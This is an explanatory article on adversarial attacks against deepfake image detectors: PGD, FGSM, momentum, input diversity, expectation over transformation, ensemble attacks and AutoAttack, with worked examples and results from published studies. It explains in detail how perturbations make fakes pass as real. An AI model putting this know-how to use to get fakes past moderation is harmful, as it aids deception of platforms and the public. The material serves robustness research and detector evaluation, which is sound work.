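# Projected gradient descent attacks on deepfake image classifiers

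## What a deepfake classifier computes and what an attacker may change

A deepfake image classifier, or detector, is a neural network that estimates how likely a picture is to be AI-generated or manipulated. A social media platform can use one for moderation, and a private user can run one on a suspicious picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that computes a small change to the pixels, called a perturbation, which pushes the detector towards the wrong answer while the picture looks much the same to a person. Researchers have known for more than a decade that neural networks in general have this weakness. It matters more for detectors than for most other classifiers because detectors are used against people who want them to fail.

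### Two kinds of fake

The word "deepfake" covers both real photographs that software has partly altered, usually in the face, and pictures that a generative model has produced entirely from random noise or a text prompt. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) makes this distinction. Within face manipulation, *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) separates identity changes, where one person's face replaces another's, from expression changes, where the face stays but takes on someone else's movements. Newer datasets are broader. The one used in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) covers 40 techniques in four families: face swapping, reenactment, editing, and synthesis of an entire face. The last family somewhat blurs the distinction between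 altered and generated pictures, since nothing of an original face remains.

Detectors for the two kinds of fake take different inputs. A detector for faked faces usually takes a crop around the face. Rössler and colleagues tracked the face in each video frame, cut out a region 1.3 times the size of the face and passed only that region to Xception, a convolutional network. On uncompressed video, this method labelled 99.41% of frames correctly, compared with 83.49% for the same network given the whole frame. Detectors for generated images take the whole picture, or a square from its middle, whatever the picture shows.

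### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255 that software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. A square of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 of them. The network reduces this list to a single raw score z, the logit, where higher means more likely fake. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability:

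p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The classifier labels a picture fake if p is at or above a threshold τ, and real if it is below. A picture with a logit of 1.5 has a probability of 0.82, so it is fake under a threshold of 0.5 and real under a threshold of 0.9. Mamede and colleagues express the distance to the decision as a margin, logit(p) − logit(τ), which is positive for a fake label and negative for a real one. An attacker who wants a fake to pass as real only has to push that margin below zero.

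A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine photographs, so researchers have to choose where to set it. Mamede and colleagues choose the value that gives the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on real and on fake pictures) on a separate set of images. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, keep it at 0.5 when they report accuracy. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, point out that the best threshold differs from one image generator to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, note that forgers usually need only one picture, so they can generate many unperturbed pictures and keep one that happens to fall under the threshold.

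Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. Suppose two fakes have logits of 3 and 1, and two real photographs have logits of 2 and 0. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, random scoring gives 0.5, and ranking every fake below every real image gives 0. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many fakes when few real images may be flagged. The four detectors that Mavali and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.875 on unattacked images, but caught only 59.7% of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 5% of real images.

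### CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors

A CNN-based detector is built on a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the picture and combines their responses over many layers. In the standard example, Wang and colleagues took ResNet-50, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. During training they blurred and JPEG-compressed many of the images at random, so that the network would not rely on details that such processing destroys. The resulting detector worked on several generators absent from the training set. But when Ojha and colleagues later ran this kind of detector on images from a latent diffusion model, a newer type of generator, it correctly labelled 99.61% of the real images but only 3.05% of the fakes. They argue that the network had learned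 the fingerprint of one family of generators and treated any image without it as real.

CLIP-based detectors reuse a model that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with their text, not to find fakes. Ojha and colleagues leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train a single linear layer on the 768 numbers it produces for each picture, so the logit is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators, this improved accuracy by 23.39 percentage points over the previous best method. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) instead trains a linear support vector machine on features from the next-to-last layer, using real photographs paired with fakes generated from the same captions. CLIP's features are harder to interpret than a CNN's. Willi and colleagues found that higher fake scores correlated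 with cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished pictures, and lower scores with the messier conditions of real photography. These correlations differed considerably between training datasets.

### Why the traces are easy to disturb

Much of the evidence that separates a fake from a photograph is faint. To make it visible, Wang and colleagues had to subtract a blurred copy from each image, average the frequency content of about 2,000 such remainders, and look for regular dots and lines in the result. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues call these traces "subtle and easily perturbed" in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024). Ordinary processing such as JPEG compression and blur directly suppresses the fine local patterns that many detectors use, according to *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026).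 The accuracy of Rössler and colleagues' Xception detector fell from 99.41% on raw video to 85.49% on heavily compressed video.

The problem remains after seven more years of work. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), the report of a competition with 36 types of image transformation, still lists weak robustness to such changes as a fundamental limitation of existing detectors. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), four earlier detectors lost between roughly 9 and 17 points of balanced accuracy as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 30. The paper's new detector lost only 2.4 points, so training and design can make a detector much more tolerant of compression.

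A detector that tolerates compression can still be vulnerable to an attack. In a simplified detector, raising any one of the 150,528 colour values by one step out of 255 might shift the logit by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. The effects of random one-step noise mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total shift of 0.0001 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.04, which is too small to matter. An attacker who knows the right direction for each value gets the full sum, about 15. That would take a picture from a logit of 5, where the detector is more than 99% sure of a fake, to −10. Real detectors are more complicated, so PGD moves in small steps and recomputes the directions each time, but chosen changes still shift the logit far more than random ones.

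De Rosa and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors are just as vulnerable as CNN-based ones to an attacker with full access, even though CLIP-based detectors rely on broader features of the picture.

### The attacker's goal and access

Most attackers want a fake to pass as real, but perturbing a genuine photograph can also make a detector classify it as fake, which would help someone who wants to discredit true evidence. Mamede and colleagues perturb only fakes. Mavali and colleagues, and Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) in *RAID*, perturb both real and generated images, each towards the wrong label. De Rosa and colleagues regard fake-to-real attacks as more dangerous in practice.

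What the attacker knows about the detector matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the logit. De Rosa and colleagues seem a bit harsh in dismissing the fooling of a known detector as "little more than a classroom exercise", because defenders need to know the worst case and many research detectors are public downloads. Anyone who deploys one of these unchanged gives attackers white-box access.

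In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target network computes the perturbation on a different detector, the source, and hopes that it also works on the target. Mamede and colleagues use a strict form, in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights, gradients or predictions while computing the perturbation.

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target and see its outputs can also change a picture slightly, resubmit it and use the responses to guide further changes. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, distinguish score-based attacks, where the target returns a number, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the label. They consider both often infeasible in the real world because they require many queries. Mavali and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries per image and found their query attack among the least effective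 of the five attacks they tried, but they attribute this partly to the limit, so an attacker who could make more queries might do better.

### Measuring the change

Some limit on the perturbation is necessary, or the attacker could simply replace the fake with a real photograph. The usual limit is on the maximum change. If δ is the list of changes to all the colour values, the rule is that no entry may exceed the budget ε in either direction:

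max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With a budget of 8/255, every colour value in the picture may change by up to 8 at once, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The alternative is the Euclidean measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which limits the total and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. On the 0-to-1 scale, a Euclidean budget of 1 would allow a single colour value to go from black to full brightness, or all 150,528 values to move by about two-thirds of 1/255 each.

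The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts both measures on a common scale. It equals 20 · log₁₀(1/r) decibels (dB), where r is the root-mean-square change as a fraction of the full colour range. A higher PSNR means less distortion. If every value changes by the full maximum-change budget ε, then r = ε and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(1/ε) dB.

| Budget ε | Share of the full colour range | PSNR if every value moves by the full budget |
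|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 48 dB |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 42 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24 dB |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 18 dB |

These are worst cases, and actual attacks often use less than the full budget. The PGD images of Mavali and colleagues at 8/255 averaged about 34 dB, a typical change of about 5 steps. De Rosa and colleagues, who use the Euclidean measure for PGD, report averages above 36 dB at the strength they label 8 and above 30 dB at 16. Their labels are not directly comparable with the table's, because their "16" is closer in distortion to the table's 8/255 than to its 16/255.

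PSNR counts a change in smooth sky the same as a change in rough grass, where people are less likely to notice it. Two other measures are designed to match human perception more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two pictures, and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal features are, so 0 means identical. On the attacked images of Eddoubi and colleagues, SSIM averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and then 0.40. They decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any of the three budgets, because these measures record distortion and do not establish what a person can see. Serrano and colleagues instead chose their budget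 of 9/255 after a qualitative study of visibility.

### Three meanings of "attack success rate"

Papers in this field report an attack success rate (ASR), and they use the term for three different quantities.

Serrano and colleagues report the share of all attacked images that the detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. Mamede and colleagues report the share of images flipped among those the target detector labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a detector correctly labels 800 of 1,000 fakes, and an attack flips 400 of those while the 200 it already had wrong stay wrong. The first measure gives 60% and the second gives 50%. A perturbation that changed no labels would score 20% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The gap is widest where the detector was already weak, as when Serrano and colleagues move their detectors to an unfamiliar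 dataset and the average AUROC on clean images drops from 0.954 to 0.798.

Eddoubi and colleagues define ASR as the relative fall in AUROC:

ASR = 100 × (AUROC before − AUROC after) / AUROC before

Mavali and colleagues use the same formula but call it the AUROC drop ratio. They reject ASR in the usual sense because a high value can reflect either a powerful attack or a poor detector, though this objection applies mainly to the share misclassified. The relative fall can also mislead. A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.50 has become useless, but its ASR under this formula is 49.5%, which someone used to counting flipped images would read as half the fakes still being caught. A detector that falls from 0.70 to 0.50 gets an ASR of only 28.6%. To reach 100%, an attack must invert the ranking completely.

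These definitions can't be converted into one another, because the relative fall in AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and the other two do. Suppose a detector gives every fake a logit of 2 and every real photograph a logit of −2, with the threshold at 0, and an attack can shift any logit by 3. If the attacker perturbs only the fakes, their logits drop to −1 and they all pass as real, so the ASR is 100% by either count of images. But the fakes still score above the real photographs, so the AUROC stays at 1 and its relative fall is zero. If the attacker also perturbs the real photographs, their logits rise to 1, the AUROC drops to 0 and its relative fall is 100%, although the number of fakes that pass as real hasn't changed.

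## How PGD builds a perturbation, with a worked example

In the simplified detector above, every colour value had the same effect on the logit, and the attacker already knew which way to push each one. With a real network, the attacker has to compute those directions, and they change as the picture changes. PGD extends a simpler method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the directions once and takes a single large step.

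### The fast gradient sign method

An attack needs a quantity to increase. The usual choice is the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's output is for an image whose true label is known. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. For a fake image, the standard cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p = log(1 + e^(−z))

where p is the fake probability, z is the logit and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so raising it pushes a fake towards the real label. For a genuine photograph the loss is −log(1 − p), and raising it pushes the photograph towards the fake label.

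The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels lists, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list from one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near the original image x. If gᵢ is the gradient's entry for colour value i, then

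L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Each colour value adds its own term to this sum. If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice for each one is to move by the full ε in the direction that makes its term positive:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. A colour value with a tiny effect on L moves as far as one with a large effect, because the budget limits each value separately. Under a Euclidean budget, which all the values share, De Rosa and colleagues instead divide the gradient by its length, so each value moves in proportion to its effect.

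### A linear detector with 196,608 inputs

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. Take a detector whose logit is a weighted sum of these values, on the 0-to-1 scale, plus a constant, and let the average size of a weight be 0.001. The gradient of the logit is then just the list of weights, whatever the image. To lower the logit, FGSM subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative one. With a budget of 2/255, and leaving aside values already at the end of the colour range, the logit falls by

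196,608 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.54

If a fake image has a logit of 1, the classifier assigns it a 73% probability of being fake. The attack lowers the logit to −0.54 and the probability to 37%, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels the image real.

Random signs again barely change the logit. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is 0.001 × 2/255 × √196,608, or about 0.0035.

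Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output shifts by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one. When they tested it on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The limit on each pixel's change was a quarter of the full brightness range, far larger than the limits used against deepfake detectors, but the digit images have only 784 pixels, so the sum has far fewer terms. In another experiment, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training it on images with random noise of the same size only reduced that to 86.2%, as one would expect if random noise hardly moves the output.

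### From one step to many

Deepfake detectors are not linear in the pixels. Even a detector that adds only a linear layer to CLIP is nonlinear, because CLIP's encoder is a deep network. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear formula in each region of the space of possible images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many such regions, more densely than a line in a random direction does, which contradicts FGSM's assumption of linearity.

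In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report that the logit of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along the line from an image to a successful adversarial example (an image altered so that the network mislabels it). Both this and the previous finding can be true, despite their apparent conflict, because a line can cross many regions with similar slopes. But their lines ended at images that a long search had already found, so the result doesn't show that the gradient at the original image points to a good end point. De Rosa and colleagues note that the single step is optimal only as the budget approaches zero.

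The remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new image and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method, which changes each colour value by one level at a time and clips the result to the budget after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified it as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints, and ran it from random starting points. The update is

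x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The method climbs the loss, and the word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With one step of size ε from the original image, the formula reduces to FGSM.

The projection moves any image that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it. For a limit on the maximum change, this works on each colour value separately and can include the limits of the colour range:

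new value = min( max( proposed value, xᵢ − ε, 0 ), xᵢ + ε, 1 )

Here xᵢ is always the original value, not the one from the previous step, because otherwise the perturbation could grow by another ε each time. With a budget of 8 levels, a value that started at 100 and reached 110 goes back to 108. One that started at 250 and reached 257 goes back to 255, the brightest value an image file can hold. Under a Euclidean budget, the projection scales down the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

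A perturbation can reach the edge of the budget only if the number of steps times the step size is at least ε, and the attack needs some further steps to correct its direction. For a budget of 8 levels, the basic iterative method takes ten steps of one level. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two levels when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

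A random start moves every colour value by a random amount within the budget before the first step. This keeps the attack from depending on the gradient at the original image, which may lead to a poor end point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. One run therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the loss PGD can reach on networks like theirs, although more runs with more steps still found more errors. On a network trained to resist PGD on handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% when they took the best of 20 runs of 100 steps.

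The last step is to round the colour values, because PGD treats colours as continuous while an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole levels. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest whole number and observe that this slightly weakens the attack. When the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding can't push a value outside it. The loss of strength matters most for very small perturbations, since any change of less than half a level disappears. The loss is negligible at budgets of 8/255 and above. When Eddoubi and colleagues saved their attacked images as PNG files, which are lossless, no detector's AUROC changed by more than 0.01.

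### Three colour values over four steps

A small nonlinear detector shows why the repeated gradients matter. It has three inputs, A, B and C, with starting values of 100, 180 and 254. If a, b and c are the changes to them in colour levels, the logit is

z = 1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.08ab − 0.1c

The term 0.08ab makes the detector nonlinear, because the effect of changing A depends on how much B has already changed, and vice versa. The attack starts from the original image, which is a fake, and has a budget of 4 levels and a step size of 2 levels. In the table, a slope is the change in the logit per level, so the attack lowers a value with a positive slope and raises one with a negative slope.

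| Step | A | B | C | Slopes for A, B, C | Logit | Fake probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 180 | 254 | +0.20, +0.10, −0.10 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 98 | 178 | 255 | +0.04, −0.06, −0.10 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 2 | 96 | 180 | 255 | +0.20, −0.22, −0.10 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 3 | 96 | 182 | 255 | +0.36, −0.22, −0.10 | −0.34 | 42% |
| 4 | 96 | 184 | 255 | +0.52, −0.22, −0.10 | −0.78 | 31% |

In the first step, A and B both go down by 2. C would go up by 2 to 256, but the colour range caps it at 255, where it stays. At the new image, the slope for B has changed sign, because raising B helps the attack now that A is lower. The second step takes B back up to 180, while A continues down to 96, the edge of its budget. In the third step, the update would lower A to 94, but the projection returns it to 96. B keeps rising until it reaches its limit of 184.

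FGSM would use only the slopes in the first row. Based on those slopes, moving each value as far as it can go, to 96, 176 and 255, should lower the logit to −0.3. The actual logit there is 0.98, almost where it started, because the ab term cancels most of the drop. PGD with the same budget reaches −0.78, the lowest logit any permitted change can produce.

### Steps that are too large, poor starts and vanishing gradients

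On the same detector, steps that are too large can keep PGD from finding the good image. With a step of 8 levels, twice the budget, the first step lands on the FGSM image, where the logit is 0.98. The slopes for A and B are both negative there, so the second step sends both to their upper limits, where the logit is 3.38. Both slopes are positive at that point, so the third step returns to the FGSM image, and the attack alternates between these two images for as long as it runs. If the steps are very small, the attack may use them all before it reaches a useful perturbation.

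A run can also end with a poor result when the step size is sensible. If a random start puts A 3 levels above its original value and B 3 levels below, the next step of 2 levels takes them to the limits at +4 and −4, and the slopes there keep them at those limits. The logit is 0.02, so the image still counts as fake under a probability threshold of 0.5. A second random start might well succeed, so careful testers run PGD several times and keep the best result.

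Vanishing gradients are harder to notice. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a fake is the gradient of the logit multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the detector's output probability. This factor is close to zero when p is very close to 1. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a small factor does no harm, but a factor of exactly zero leaves every pixel unchanged. Rounding can cause this: if the software computes p before the loss in 32-bit arithmetic, p becomes exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17.

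Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 classifier in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD seemed to fail. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack succeeded much more often. A detector that appears to withstand PGD may therefore only be producing extreme logits.

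Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better perturbations than PGD. Croce and Hein's results show that a PGD run with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss can badly overestimate robustness, but they don't refute the conjecture for gradient methods as a class.

### Cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner margin loss

Carlini and Wagner avoid the probability and work with the logits directly. Their loss, in the form that Mamede and colleagues use for two-class deepfake detectors, is

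L_CW = max( m + κ, 0 ), with m = logit(p) − logit(τ)

Here m is the margin above the decision threshold τ, and the attacker minimizes this loss instead of maximizing it. The constant κ sets how far past the threshold the image should go. With κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the loss reaches zero when the fake probability is 27%. With a threshold of 0.9, it reaches zero at 77%, which is comfortably within the range that detector classifies as real. Once the loss is zero, its gradient is also zero, and the attack stops changing the image. A larger κ makes the perturbation go further than the source detector requires, which leaves some room for error on a different detector.

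Carlini and Wagner's original attack also has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss, and searches for the constant that gives the smallest successful change. Mamede and colleagues keep the loss but cap the change at 8/255, which makes their attack closer to PGD than the original is.

In tests on classifiers with many classes, the choice of loss matters a lot. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in result quality, and cross-entropy performed worst. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks, Croce and Hein's best standard version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

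These gains are unlikely to carry over to an attack on a single deepfake detector. With two classes, the attack has only one logit to change, and both losses move it in the same direction. Their gradients have the same sign at every pixel, so PGD with sign steps follows the same path under either loss until the Carlini–Wagner loss reaches zero or the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The choice of loss matters more when the attack averages over several detectors or several versions of the image, because the two losses weight the parts of the average differently.

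### Overfitting to the source, momentum and random resizing

A perturbation that works perfectly on the source detector can fail on every other one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as overfitting. An iterative attack follows one network's gradient greedily and settles on an image that exploits peculiarities of that network. FGSM underfits the source network, but the perturbations it does find are somewhat more likely to work on others. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise describes stronger attacks as typically less transferable. Eddoubi and colleagues stop after ten steps partly for this reason.

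Momentum counters overfitting by averaging the gradient over past steps. Dong and colleagues keep a running total G and take the sign of that instead of the latest gradient:

G⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ · G⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so each step contributes equally, and μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. A colour value's gradients cancel if their sign keeps changing and build up if it stays the same over many steps. Clipping interferes with this to some extent. Carlini and Wagner warn that it moves the image to a point the momentum calculation does not account for.

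Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, instead vary the image. At each step, with some probability, their attack, DI²-FGSM, randomly resizes and zero-pads the current image before computing the gradient. The attack therefore tends towards perturbations that depend less on exact pixel positions and still work after small changes of scale and position.

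They tested these methods on ordinary image classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 15 levels. Every network had labelled all 5,000 test images correctly beforehand. The following table shows the share of images that each network got wrong when the perturbations came from one source network, Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
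| Iterative FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

Iterating raises the success rate on the source network from about two-thirds to nearly 100%, but cuts it on the other two networks by a third or more. Adding momentum and resizing together more than quadruples the iterative attack's success rate on those two networks without reducing it on the source. However, according to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing can reduce transfer when the source was trained adversarially, meaning on attacked images with their correct labels.

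### Averaging over transformations

Expectation over transformation (EOT) has a related mechanism and a different aim. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted perturbations that would still work after someone had printed and photographed them. Instead of the loss on one image, the attack maximises the average loss over random transformations T, such as rotation, rescaling or added noise:

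maximise E_T[ L(T(x + δ), y) ]

The attack can't compute this average exactly, so at each step it draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Xie and colleagues' method draws at most one transformation per step. Mamede and colleagues' CW-EOT combines EOT with the Carlini–Wagner loss. It uses ten draws per step of slight rotation, shifting, rescaling and noise, so 100 steps take a thousand forward and backward passes per image.

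Athalye and colleagues applied this idea to a 3D-printed turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. A perturbation generally has to be larger, and therefore more visible, to survive a wider range of transformations.

### Attacking several detectors at once

An ensemble attack computes one perturbation against several source detectors, on the reasoning that a change which fools all of them is more likely to fool another. Eddoubi and colleagues average the cross-entropy losses of M detectors:

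L_ens = (1/M) · Σ Lₘ(x + δ, y)

The rest of PGD stays the same. Because of the factor (1 − p) above, the average gives the most weight to detectors that the image already fools. Suppose three detectors assign a fake image logits of 4, 0 and −4. Their gradients enter the average with weights of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, so the detector that still confidently labels the image fake has almost no influence on the next step. The Carlini–Wagner loss would do the reverse and drop any detector that the image has fooled by more than κ.

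Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining networks, by averaging their losses, predicted probabilities or logits. Averaging the logits worked best in their tests on ordinary image classifiers. For two-class detectors, this means lowering the mean logit, which gives every detector the same weight regardless of its confidence. But a detector whose logits vary over a wider range still has more influence on the perturbation.

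### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that users don't have to choose a step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget, the setting that made the attack on the three-value detector alternate forever. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. APGD also includes a momentum term.

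With this rule, even without momentum, the attack that failed on the three-value detector succeeds. The first halving reduces the step to 4 levels, and the attack still alternates, now between logits of 0.90 and 0.98. The second halving reduces the step to 2 levels, and the attack starts from the better of those two images and follows the path in the table down to a logit of −0.78.

On real networks, APGD is only modestly stronger than standard PGD. With cross-entropy, it reduced the average accuracy of the 43 classifiers to 54.00%, less than a percentage point lower than the best standard version of PGD did. Its main advantage is that it needs no tuning, so a tester can't make a defence look good by choosing a bad step size.

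AutoAttack is a standard test that combines four attacks and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still succeed where gradients vanish. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10% below the published figure.

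One of AutoAttack's four parts, the second version of APGD, doesn't work on a two-class detector. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the gap between the two highest logits by the gap between the first and the third, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. With two classes there is no third logit, and dividing the gap by itself would give a constant, which has no useful gradient. Mamede and colleagues therefore run only the other three parts on deepfake detectors, and use the threshold-adjusted margin so that these attacks aim for the label the detector would actually assign.

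## The first attacks on deepfake detectors, 2020 to 2021

Three groups published attacks on deepfake detectors between February and April 2020, more than five years after FGSM and almost three years after PGD. All three used existing gradient attacks developed for ordinary image classifiers, and with full access to the detector, they made it label nearly every fake as real. A follow-up study later that year tested whether attacks made against one detector from a large public competition also worked on others.

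### Changes of one colour level

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked the ResNet-50 detector of Wang and colleagues, then one of the best at recognising images from unfamiliar generators. The detector appeared robust, with an AUROC of 0.97 on 94,036 images that stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring. They tested it on the profile picture of Andrew Walz, a fictitious candidate for the US Congress whose account Twitter had verified. The detector rated the original picture 87% likely to be fake, but rated it 99% likely to be real after they added a perturbation too small to see.

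They developed five attacks, and only one of them is close to ordinary PGD.

| Attack | What it changes | How it differs from PGD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-maximising | Every pixel, by at most 1/255 | Hardly at all | AUROC 0.0005 |
| Distortion-minimising | As few pixels as possible, by at most 1/255 | Searches for the smallest successful change | 71.3% of fakes pass when 2% of pixels change |
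| Universal patch | A visible square of 24 by 24 pixels | One patch for all images, with no limit on the change inside it | AUROC 0.085 |
| Latent-space | An input to the image generator | Doesn't edit pixels | AUROC 0.17 |
| Transfer | A few pixels, by at most 1/255 | Uses the gradients of a different detector | AUROC 0.22 |

Before the attacks, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the images. The loss-maximising attack sets a limit on how much each pixel can change, then lowers the logit by gradient descent. With a limit of one level out of 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, the AUROC fell to 0.0005. At that value, an attacked fake scores higher than a genuine photograph in only one of 2,000 random pairs. When the attack changed just 40% of the pixels, the AUROC was 0.27.

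The distortion-minimising attack began as a standard Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the Euclidean change needed to get a fake past the detector's threshold. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 5% of real images. A Euclidean distortion of 0.02 reduced the share of fakes caught to 50%, and a distortion of 0.1 reduced it to 0.1%. Reducing a ResNet-50 that recognises everyday objects to chance performance takes a distortion more than 16 times larger than 0.02.

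These perturbations were too small to be preserved when the image was saved. Saving rounds each colour value to a whole level, which erases any change of less than half a level, and a Euclidean distortion of 0.02 allows at most 104 of the image's 150,528 colour values to change by half a level or more. Carlini and Farid therefore switched to changing as few pixels as possible, by one level each. After each successful run, the attack restores the pixels that changed least, excludes them from further changes and searches again. Half of the fakes passed as real with changes to 1% of their pixels, 89.7% with changes to 4%, and nearly all with changes to less than 11%. The altered images still fooled the detector when saved as PNGs or compressed JPEGs.

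Turning real photographs into apparent fakes was harder than the reverse, which surprised the researchers. Getting half of the photographs mislabelled required changing just under 7% of the pixels.

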